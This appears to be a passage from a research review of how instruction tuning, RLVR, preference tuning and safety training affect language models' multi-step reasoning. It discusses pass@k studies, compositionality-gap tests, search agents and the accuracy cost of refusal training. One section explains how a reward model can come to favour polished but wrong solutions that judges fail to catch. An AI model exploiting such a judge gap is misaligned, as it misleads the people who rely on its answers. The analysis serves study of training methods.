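A model that performed each individual operation perfectly learned nothing from RLVR because it never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. One hundred examples that combined the operations were enough for it to start learning from RLVR.

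Gemma-3-1B was only an apparent exception to the rule. After training on the two operations separately, it also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, yet RLVR raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RLVR, and those rare successes were enough for RLVR to improve it. A tester should therefore measure success on the problems and at the sampling settings that RLVR will use.

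The model in the last row of the table is a problem for the second measurement. It scored zero when Qu tested the second operation alone, which would classify it as acquisition-limited, but it used the operation correctly in some complete solutions and improved under RLVR. Qu accepts that the step scores have not yet been shown to improve on predictions from pass@k. They may still help explain why a model fails. Another way to investigate a failure is to give the model the first part of a correct solution and see whether it can finish. If it can, the obstacle was probably starting or planning the solution.

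The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and real mathematics problems rarely divide into one agreed list of steps. Bansal and colleagues found that, on ordinary benchmarks, checkpoints with higher pass@k before RLVR generally also had higher pass@k afterwards, which provides some support for the first measurement.

### When loss of variety matters

RLVR often makes a model's answers to the same problem more alike. Zhang and colleagues' base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings in 16 responses to an AIME problem, compared with 3.2 for the RLVR model. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, so counting openings exaggerates how much the reasoning narrowed.

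In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) found that after RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 5.4% of problems that the base model had not, and failed 6.3% that the base model had solved. Many of these gains and losses may be due to chance, since they often involve problems that a model rarely solves. The change was clearer on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where RLVR raised the pass@1 of a small Qwen coding model from 42.3% to 56.7% but lowered its pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%.

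In the programming test, the RLVR model is better for someone who will read only one answer, but the base model is better if a program can run hundreds of attempts and keep any that passes the tests. Variety also matters when developers plan more reinforcement learning, because training cannot reward a solution that the model no longer samples.

Choosing the most common of several answers requires less variety than checking each one, because a correct answer that appears only rarely won't win the vote. On the four years of AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, RLVR raised the accuracy of a 16-answer vote from 16.7% to 25.8%, even though the responses became more alike.

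Kim and colleagues tried to preserve variety by periodically updating the model so that its reward would stay high under small changes to its parameters. On the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of lost problems from 6.3% to 2.8%. Average pass@256 rose from 64.8% with ordinary RLVR to 67.3%, and pass@1 fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. Both differences are within the reported uncertainty, but pass@256 also improved on average with two other training algorithms and a second model.

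Zhang and colleagues combined two models, and their results suggest that higher accuracy does not require the loss. With 4% of its tokens taken from the other model, the base model nearly matched the RLVR model on a single attempt and solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, six points more than the RLVR model. It also beat the base model alone by about six points, though that difference is less certain statistically. The method takes a lot of compute because both models run at every token, so it is more useful as evidence than as a way to answer questions.

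### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

Supervised training can add solutions more directly than RLVR, because its examples may contain methods the model would almost never sample. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Bansal and colleagues found that the variety of the solutions matters. With about 23 worked solutions to each problem, supervised training alone did better at 8 and 32 attempts than either direct RLVR or supervised training followed by RLVR. But it also lowered scores on benchmarks outside mathematics, while direct RLVR left them almost unchanged.

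These experiments used worked mathematics solutions, so they provide little evidence about instruction tuning on general requests, where most examples contain no multi-step problem. Munjal and colleagues' comparison of eight pairs covers broader tuning but cannot separate the effects of its stages.

None of these studies isolates preference tuning, but the reweighting formula applies to it in principle, with the judge's score as the reward. Tuning can then make correct solutions rarer if the judge scores wrong ones higher. For example, if β is 0.25 and the judge gives a persuasive wrong answer a score of 1 and a plain correct one a score of 0.5, tuning multiplies the wrong answer's frequency relative to the correct one's by e², or about 7.4.

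A model can also learn solutions from preference data that it would rarely have produced on its own, when another model wrote many of the preferred responses, as with Olmo 3. A rise in pass@k after preference tuning could then include some of these solutions. Sampling several hundred answers from the checkpoints just before and just after preference tuning, with the same prompt and grader, would show whether the tuning expanded or reduced the range of problems the model can solve.

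## How to separate missing facts from failure to combine them

Tuning can raise a model's score on multi-hop questions by improving its recall of the facts or its ability to combine them, and the score alone does not show which improved. A tester can separate the two by also asking for each fact on its own, then looking only at the multi-hop questions for which the model got every fact right.

### The compositionality gap

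*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the compositionality gap, the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong out of those whose single-hop parts it answers correctly. If a model answers both parts of 200 questions correctly but gets 80 of those full questions wrong, its gap is 40%.

They tested the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that increasing model size does not close the gap, since it persisted up to 175 billion parameters.

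Press and colleagues narrowed the gap with self-ask, a prompt that leads the model to write and answer follow-up questions before it gives a final answer. For the river through Mozart's birthplace, the model would first write "Where was Mozart born?" and answer "Salzburg", which leaves a single-hop question about Salzburg. The prompt adds no facts about Mozart or the river, so if the model answers a question correctly only with self-ask, it already had the facts.

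Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. The tasks were to give the birth year of a book's author, name the capital of the country a park is in, add 100 to a number and double the result, and translate a word's antonym into Spanish.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
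| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Here the gap did shrink as models grew, but by less and less, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion one. The reasoning models, R1 and o4-mini, could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly. The comparison does not show whether the reasoning models combine facts better or just had room to write down the first fact. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have smaller gaps.

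The measure also compares models on different sets of questions, because a model that knows more facts qualifies for more questions, probably including harder ones. And a correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal state of Llama 3 3B at each layer into the words it most strongly favoured. When the model correctly translated an antonym into Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared in the middle layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. The model may have learned a direct link from the film to the year.

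### How better recall raises multi-hop scores

Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time and, when it has both, combines them correctly 70% of the time. If these successes are independent, it answers 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 57% of two-hop questions correctly. Tuning that raises recall to 95% raises the score to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 63%, although the model combines facts no better than before. Tuning that left recall at 90% but raised the rate of correct combination to 78% would also give 63%.

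The compositionality gap should distinguish these two improvements, but unreliable recall can distort it too. Suppose a model recalls any given fact correctly 90% of the time, depending on the wording, and fails to combine two facts 30% of the time even when it recalls both. Answering each part correctly once doesn't guarantee that it will recall both facts again inside the full question. Of the questions whose parts it had answered correctly, it would get only 57% right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7), so the measured gap would be 43% instead of 30%. Raising recall to 95% would shrink the measured gap to 37%, which would look like better combining even though only recall had improved.

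### The double-gate protocol

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, designed a stricter test to deal with this problem. For each multi-hop question, the tester does the following:

1. List the facts that the answer depends on, and write several differently worded questions about each.
2. Ask all of them. The multi-hop question passes the first gate only if the model gets every wording of every fact right.
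3. Ask for each fact separately in the form in which the full question uses it. The multi-hop question passes the second gate only if all these answers are right.
4. Ask the full question. The failure rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that passed both gates.

The first gate requires answers to be correct as well as consistent, so it also removes facts the model is confidently wrong about. It excluded 15% to 44% of the questions that would have passed the second gate alone.

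Yu and colleagues wrote 390 questions about the dates of historical events. The depth of a question is roughly the number of dates needed to answer it. At depth 2, the model compares two events more than 50 years apart. At greater depths, it ranks several events or finds one that happened after a given event or between two others. The depth-2 questions are easier than the Mozart example because the model can look up each fact without the other.

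Three tuned models recalled single facts about equally well but failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the depth-2 questions that passed both gates. Yu and colleagues call this difference "composition collapse". They report three more tests on the same models in their appendices. All columns after the first give failure rates.

| Model | Single facts recalled | Depth 2 (17–25 questions) | Short chains (360 questions) | Harder short chains | Science and history (88–100 questions) |
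|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 12% | 11% | 50% | 27% |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88% | 47% | 16% | 40% | 24% |

The 47% is 9 failures out of 19, about what a model would get by guessing which of two events came first. On the 360-question test, where all the models answered the same questions, DeepHermes failed only 16% of them. It also did better than Qwen2.5 on the last two tests, so the data do not support ranking either model above the other. Qwen3's lead is more consistent, but it nearly disappears when the questions include science.

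Some correct answers were recorded as failures. One published example asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3 answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct, but the answer key listed the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another key wrongly places the French Revolution between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War. The language model that graded the answers was also too strict. In a check of 225 answers, it accepted 72% of the DeepHermes answers that a human judged correct but only 24% of those from Qwen2.5. The check deliberately included many difficult cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower, but this bias could change which model looks better.

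### What the training comparison supports

Yu and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's lead to RLVR and contrast it with DeepHermes, which learned by imitating written reasoning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contradicts this account. Qwen trained its flagship models in four stages, including reinforcement learning, but trained the smaller ones, including the 8B model, by distillation, teaching them to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes, the best and worst models at depth 2, were therefore both trained by distillation, though the kind of distillation differed and they started from different base models.

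A more useful experiment trained copies of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same questions of depths 2 and 4. Before this training, the model failed 69.8% of the depth-4 questions that passed both gates. Supervised training on the answers alone lowered the failure rate to 63.8%, supervised training on reasoning and answers raised it to 76.9%, and RLVR lowered it to 24.5%.

Training may have included the test questions. The RLVR run used 120 questions of depths 2 and 4, and the benchmark contains exactly 120 questions of those depths. The counts also match for the longer runs, which used 210 and 300 questions, and Yu and colleagues describe no separate training set. RLVR also rewarded answers by the same matching rule as the test, which gave it an advantage over supervised training.

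Depths left out of training provide a cleaner test. These are the failure percentages for the untrained model and four RLVR runs:

| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 52.4 | 76.9 |
| 2, 4 and 6, longer training | 0.0 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 71.9 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, longer training | 0.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |

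Training on depths 2 and 4 helped somewhat at depth 6. At depth 8, failures fell sharply only when training included that depth. No run trained without it improved by more than 10 points there, and a gain that small could be chance with fewer than 40 questions. The untrained model resembles Qu's composition-limited regime, in which a model can do each step but rarely combines them. RLVR seems to have taught it to combine dates in questions of particular lengths, or to answer particular questions, more than it taught a method that works at any length.

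### How much writing out the steps helps

The standard prompt allowed a few sentences of reasoning. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B could write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, and it solved 23 of 32 questions that it had previously failed. This is consistent with the three- to fivefold reduction in failures that Yu and colleagues report. At depth 4, however, the overall failure rate only halved, from 56.8% to 28.6%.

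Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained less from a prompt that asked it to think step by step. Its failure rate fell from 69.8% to 39.3% at depth 4 and from 78.9% to 68.8% at depth 6, but did not improve at depth 2. The prompt also lowered its recall of single facts from 90% to 80%, so fewer questions passed the gates, and the failure rates with and without the prompt cover different sets of questions. Even so, many of the failures came from too little written reasoning rather than a fixed inability to combine facts.

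Yu and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 failed 89% of qualifying questions when the prompt supplied all the facts. This would rule out recall as the main obstacle, but their figures contradict each other. On one set of 33 questions about locations, the model was 97% accurate, or one error, yet the table lists 11 errors among the 12 questions that qualified. Yu and colleagues may have counted successes as failures.

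### Whether base models lack the facts

The double-gate test could not be run on any base model because almost no questions passed the first gate. Llama-3-8B recalled 0% of the single facts, Mistral-7B 5%, and Qwen2.5-7B 14%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the base models lacked stable knowledge and that tuning supplied it.

The output format is a more likely explanation. The prompt used a chat template, gave no solved examples and required the reasoning and answer inside separate tags. The facts included the years the telephone was invented and the French Revolution began. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists MMLU scores of 66.6% for the Llama base model and 74.2% for the Qwen base model. A multiple-choice test is easier than recalling a date, but models with these scores should know more than 0% or 14% of such dates.

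Yu and colleagues' own results also support this conclusion. After they trained the Mistral base model with RLVR on about 200 date questions, it correctly answered all 34 depth-4 questions that passed both gates. Rewarding right answers on so few questions could hardly have taught the model dozens of dates, so the base model probably contained most of them already. Khalil and Mourad also found that, with prompts suited to them, base models recalled facts better than their tuned versions.

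To find out whether tuning improved recall or combination, a tester should run both gates on the base model with solved examples in the prompt. Comparing failure rates only on questions where both models pass the gates would also keep differences in knowledge from making the test harder for one model.

### Whether models must learn to combine facts in pretraining

Some failures to combine facts may start before any tuning. Karmim and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy. Every biography stated single facts in several wordings. For one group of people, the pretraining text also included sentences that combined facts, such as one that gives the birthday of Ana's closest friend without naming the friend. The other group never appeared in such sentences.

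Without any combined text in pretraining, the models recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions raised this to just 8%, even for the people those questions were about. With the best mixture of combined text, the models reached 76% on people who appeared in that text but not in the two-hop fine-tuning questions. For people who never appeared in the combined text, accuracy stayed at 1–2%. The models' recall of single facts about that group was 82% in the same run, so a general ability to combine facts would have produced far more correct answers.

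Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined facts in pretraining is necessary, and that it teaches associations about particular people more than a reusable method. Three-hop accuracy stayed near 1% even for the exposed group, which supports the second conclusion. Text that named the friend helped only when the mixture also included text that left the name out. The models had to answer at once, without writing the friend's name first, so the result does not apply to a tuned model that works in steps.

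In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on invented symbols and varied which facts appeared in two-hop training examples. The model could handle a first fact that was new to these examples, but failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own. They found that whether the second fact must appear in two-hop examples depends on the network's design.

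They trace this to how the layers divide the work. The lower layers find the intermediate answer, such as the friend. The upper layers then have to look up the friend's birthday, but in training on single facts they have learned only to output an answer the lower layers have already found. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the network pass its result through the same layers a second time, it could also combine facts that had never appeared in two-hop examples.

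Writing out the intermediate answer probably works in a similar way, because the written answer goes back into the lowest layer as new input. Tuning could then greatly improve multi-hop answers by teaching a model to write the intermediate answer, even if the model still can't combine the facts without writing it down.

### Questions answered with a search tool

A search tool supplies many of the missing facts, so the model's score depends more on how it searches for and combines them. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to alternate between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. On four multi-hop benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 36% after this training, compared with 22% after similar training without the tool.

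Instruct models began with higher rewards and learned faster, but base models caught up by the end of training. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can close the gap. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, saw the same pattern with MultiSearch, which sends three queries at a time and summarises the results before continuing. Their base models often finished slightly ahead, and the researchers suggest that instruction tuning may make a model less adaptable.

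The test scores are less consistent. The table gives average accuracy on the four multi-hop benchmarks, calculated from the published results. PPO, GRPO and GDPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| System and model size | Algorithm | Started from base | Started from instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 3 billion | PPO | 17% | 25% |
| Search-R1, 3 billion | GRPO | 19% | 25% |
| Search-R1, 7 billion | PPO | 36% | 32% |
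| Search-R1, 7 billion | GRPO | 28% | 32% |
| MultiSearch, 3 billion | GRPO | 33% | 31% |
| MultiSearch, 3 billion | GDPO | 35% | 35% |
| MultiSearch, 7 billion | GRPO | 33% | 33% |
| MultiSearch, 7 billion | GDPO | 38% | 35% |

In Search-R1, after training with either algorithm, the smaller base model scored higher than the instruct model on all three single-hop benchmarks but still lower on all four multi-hop ones. The base model had apparently learned to find single facts well, but not to use one search result to plan the next search. Similar overall rewards could hide this difference because the training data mixed single-hop and multi-hop questions.

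For the larger model, the better starting point depended on the algorithm. The differences in MultiSearch are at most 3 points, too small to show that instruction tuning does lasting harm. Starting from an instruct model reliably saves training time, but its effect on the final multi-hop score depends on the rest of the setup.

### Varying attempts and searches together

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to models that use tools. Pass@(k,T) is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with up to T rounds of search per attempt. The tester estimates it for each T by applying the usual pass@k formula to attempts made under that limit.

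Raising k gives the model more attempts with the same access to information, while raising T gives it more rounds to gather information. A question about the nationality of a film's director may need two rounds, because the model can't search for the director before it has found the name. If the score rises between one round and two but hardly changes with more attempts, missing information was the main obstacle.

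Zhai and colleagues tested models on 100 HotpotQA questions of this kind, with 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of search. Their "base" model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the study measures what further training adds to an already tuned model. This starting model solved 77 questions. A copy trained by reinforcement learning on 200 other questions solved 81, and a copy trained on worked solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73.

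They conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, which would contrast with the results of Yue and colleagues on mathematics. The evidence for this is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model did not and failed one that it did, but two equally good models would show a split at least that uneven about one time in five. On a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model, at 33.5% against 36.3%. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger, since nine questions were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised training. Supervised training also reduced the average number of different search sequences in 64 attempts from 40 to 15, leaving fewer chances to recover from a bad plan.

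Both the starting model and the one trained by reinforcement learning stopped improving after two rounds of search, so the training did not teach longer chains. Zhai and colleagues also tested whether the training improved the use of retrieved facts. They took the passages from the starting model's successful attempts, removed that model's reasoning, and had both models answer from the same text. The trained model was 1.3 points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 80 questions.

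## How the choice of training data and objective changes multi-step accuracy

Two developers can tune the same base model and get opposite results on a multi-step benchmark. Much of the difference comes from the developers' choices: whether the example responses include intermediate steps, which tasks they cover, who writes them, what the reward measures, and how to add safety training. Pretraining limits what these choices can achieve, though researchers disagree about how much.

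### Whether the responses show their working

In the first large instruction-tuning experiments, most training responses were short answers. In 2021, Wei and colleagues tuned Google's FLAN models on existing language datasets reworded as instructions. The tuning helped their largest models on kinds of task left out of the training, but it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them. A year later, Chung and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM models tuned without examples of written-out reasoning (chains of thought) did worse than untuned models on benchmarks that call for step-by-step reasoning. Adding nine datasets of such examples reversed the loss.

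A developer in 2026 often starts from an instruct model that already works in steps, and has to avoid training the habit away. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, fine-tuned five such models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each dataset, they made one version of the model by supervised training and another by RLVR. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

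| Instruct model | Before | After supervised training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.5 | 30.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1.8 | 61.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 63.8 | 70.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 85.4 | 65.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 54.1 | 77.5 | 91.7 |

Supervised training on grade-school math problems lowered Gemma's score on such problems by 20 points. Molavi and colleagues think the training taught the model to imitate short answers, which overrode its tendency to reason before answering.

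The other four models improved, but their starting scores are hard to trust. The 3-billion-parameter Llama also scored 22% on a science test with four options, slightly worse than guessing. It probably failed to produce the answer format that the grader expected, in which case much of its later gain came from learning that format. Gemma didn't start with this problem, so its drop is the clearest result in the table. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained on GSM8K, but supervised training on three other datasets lowered its scores on them, including a 9-point drop on a reading test.

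Comparing the last two columns avoids the problem with the starting scores, because both kinds of training could teach the format. For the four larger models, RLVR scored 12 to 24 points higher, though it was helped somewhat by a small reward bonus for putting the reasoning in a separate block before the answer. The smallest model solved almost nothing after RLVR, as expected, because it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

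These results don't show that answer length is the cause, because the two methods differ in many other ways. Training one copy of Gemma on short solutions and another on long solutions to the same problems would be a cleaner test. Supervised training does not seem harmful in itself. When Molavi and colleagues combined their RLVR versions into a single model, they trained the connecting parts by supervised learning on reasoning that those versions had written. The combined 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 84.7% on GSM8K, slightly more than the RLVR version alone. But the RLVR weights stayed fixed, which limited how much harm the extra training could do.

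### What the data cover

*Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of four small models.

| Model | GSM8K, base → tuned | MMLU, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38% → 76% | 58% → 58% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3% → 25% | 24% → 39% |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 23% → 34% | 41% → 43% |
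| Minitron, 4 billion | 25% → 31% | 56% → 57% |

The larger Gemma's score on GSM8K doubled. He et al. say this is probably because developers now add large amounts of mathematics and code to their tuning data, and they note that reinforcement learning often contributes too. They did not test this explanation.

Better answer formatting is less likely to explain the gain here than in many such comparisons, because the prompts contained five solved examples and the grader used a flexible rule to find the final number. The unchanged MMLU score also suggests that the tuning improved something specific to mathematics. But MMLU scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options, so a model that had only become better at writing out its working would also show little gain there.

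The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Molavi and colleagues measured the tuned Gemma at 85.4% on GSM8K, 9 points higher than He and colleagues did.

If targeted data explains the doubling, the doubling is weak evidence about what tuning does in general. He and colleagues also tested LRC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by shrinking a larger one. Its GSM8K score fell from 21% to 18% after it was tuned on 200 million tokens of general conversation. The loss may not be real, because LRC's scores are unstable. When He and colleagues retrained the model with the same method and data, it reached 13% late in training and ended at 4%. Still, a large amount of conversation data did not make the model better at arithmetic.

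Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they held the base model and the number of examples constant. Training Llama-3 8B on GSM8K examples instead of chat examples changed its GSM8K score by 32 points.

Hassid and colleagues explain why developers' benchmark gains so often come from targeted data. In older machine learning, researchers split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set. Now someone first publishes a benchmark on which models do badly, and developers then collect or generate training problems that resemble it. A large gain on an established benchmark may therefore come mainly from this preparation.

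GSM8K results do not show whether a tuned model will handle insurance claims or clinical formulas better than its base model. Finding out requires comparing the two models on those tasks, or at least on a multi-step benchmark from a field the developer had no reason to target.

### Whose responses the model imitates

Few developers write all their training responses by hand. Collecting them from a stronger model is cheaper, but early experiments suggested that models trained this way learned the stronger model's style more than its ability. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated the models' responses highly, but the training brought their benchmark scores only a little closer to ChatGPT's, except on tasks that the copied data covered well.

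In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned several base models on datasets that included Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. To find out what the tuning changed, they had each tuned model write a response and compared each token with what the base model would have written at the same point.

With LoRA, the tuned model mostly agreed with its base model. The differences clustered in the first 5% of each sentence, in words such as "However" and "typically". Making the dataset 52 or 326 times larger did not noticeably improve the responses. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, altered words throughout the response. In one Llama-2 model, about 81% of the words at the most altered points also appeared in the tuning data. The model sometimes made false statements by copying words that were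 correct in a tuning example about a similar subject.

GPT-4 judged models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples to be more factual and useful than models given full fine-tuning on hundreds of times as many. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning adds neither knowledge nor skills.

Long model answers in the tuning data may be one cause of the false statements. A model that learned to give long, detailed answers sometimes began correctly and then invented details to fill the expected length. A version trained on simplified responses did this less. On a multi-step problem, padding after the answer is usually harmless, but a model that writes confidently about what it doesn't know could introduce an error into an intermediate step.

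Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion about skills goes beyond their evidence. They tested the models on open-ended requests with no answer key and deliberately left out standard benchmarks. They also used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA generally needs a higher rate, so their LoRA models may have changed only sentence openings because they had changed little overall.

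Later distillation results contradict the general claim, at least for mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. The chat responses in Alpaca mostly present conclusions, so a model that copies them can learn how a good conclusion sounds. DeepSeek-R1's long worked solutions also contain the intermediate results, the choice of method and often a correction, so a model that learns to predict them is trained on every step.

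Modern distillation also uses far more data. Hassid and colleagues trained their models on 3.2 million mathematics problems with solutions, about 60 times the number of examples in Alpaca. Neither Gudibande and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues tried anything similar, so their results still hold for training on a small collection of chat responses but are a poor guide to large-scale training on worked solutions.

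### What preference tuning rewards

OpenAI reported in 2022 that RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, including DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage of text. OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that each update also rewarded the model for predicting that text well. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study that found similar losses from RLHF in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In that study, merging the weights of different models was the most effective remedy.

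For GPT-4, OpenAI reported almost no change. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. The average conceals movement in both directions:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
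| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| GRE, verbal | 87.5% | 90.0% |

After RLHF, the model's score rose on the GRE mathematics section and fell on the SAT one, but both changes are too small to need an explanation. The scores are consistent with the model getting four more questions right out of 40 on the GRE and three fewer out of 58 on the SAT.

The lecture slides *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning* (Schmidt, 2023) quoted this comparison and described a consensus that almost all of a chatbot's capabilities come from its base model. The exams do not support so broad a claim. OpenAI sensibly left out the free-response questions because its method of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions, but this excluded the long written solutions on which tuning has the most room to help or harm. The comparison also does not cover the training recipes that developers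 have used since.

RLHF does not inherently improve multi-step accuracy, because its reward encodes human judgement, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. Judges prefer correct answers only to the extent that they can detect mistakes.

A standard reward model gives each response a score *r* such that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is

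1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Suppose A is a correct but plain solution and B is a polished one with an error in the sixth line. Judges who notice the error choose A, while those who miss it choose B 80% of the time because it reads better. If judges notice the error in 30% of comparisons, they choose A with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44. The fitted scores then satisfy *r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24, so the reward model learns to score the wrong solution higher, and training makes such solutions more common. The correct solution scores higher only if judges notice more than 37.5% of such errors. Errors are harder to notice in long solutions, so the reward model is more likely to favor wrong solutions as the number of steps grows.

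A single score for a whole solution also does not show which step is wrong. RLVR has the same weakness when its program checks only the final answer, but it still separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how well the solution reads.

Preference tuning can still raise accuracy if the preferred responses are usually the more accurate ones. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gained 12 points on MATH during preference tuning. In many of its training pairs, the preferred response was the one from the stronger model, so the choice did not depend on a judge who could be misled. This result comes from one recipe and does not show that judgements by people or another model would have the same effect. Developers who use judges can test them on problems with known answers and count how often they prefer the wrong response.

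### What safety training costs

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects reasoning models. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a Qwen instruct model that was further trained on worked solutions. They used supervised training on 1,000 examples of harmful questions from one of two datasets, going through the examples five times. DirectRefusal answers every question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain's responses contain long reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1.

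The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer. One of the benchmarks, GPQA, is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruct model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
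| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model much safer but lowered its average accuracy by 31 points, to below that of the instruct model it came from. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for the two in sequence.

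The trade-off between safety and accuracy varied in two other models. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA accuracy by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, but it also reduced harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain came from a closely related model, so the training text resembled what the model would have written itself. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after training on the same data and became no safer.

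Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the suggestion about resemblance on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Before safety training, they had the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a restatement was too long or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 57.8% before any safety training.

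| Safety data | Accuracy after training on the original text | After training on the model's own restatement |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Restating the DirectRefusal data recovered most of the lost accuracy and made the model only slightly less safe. The model responded safely to 96% of harmful requests on three tests, compared with 99.5% after training on the original text and 38% before training. Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they added more of the original data and rose as they replaced more of it with restatements.

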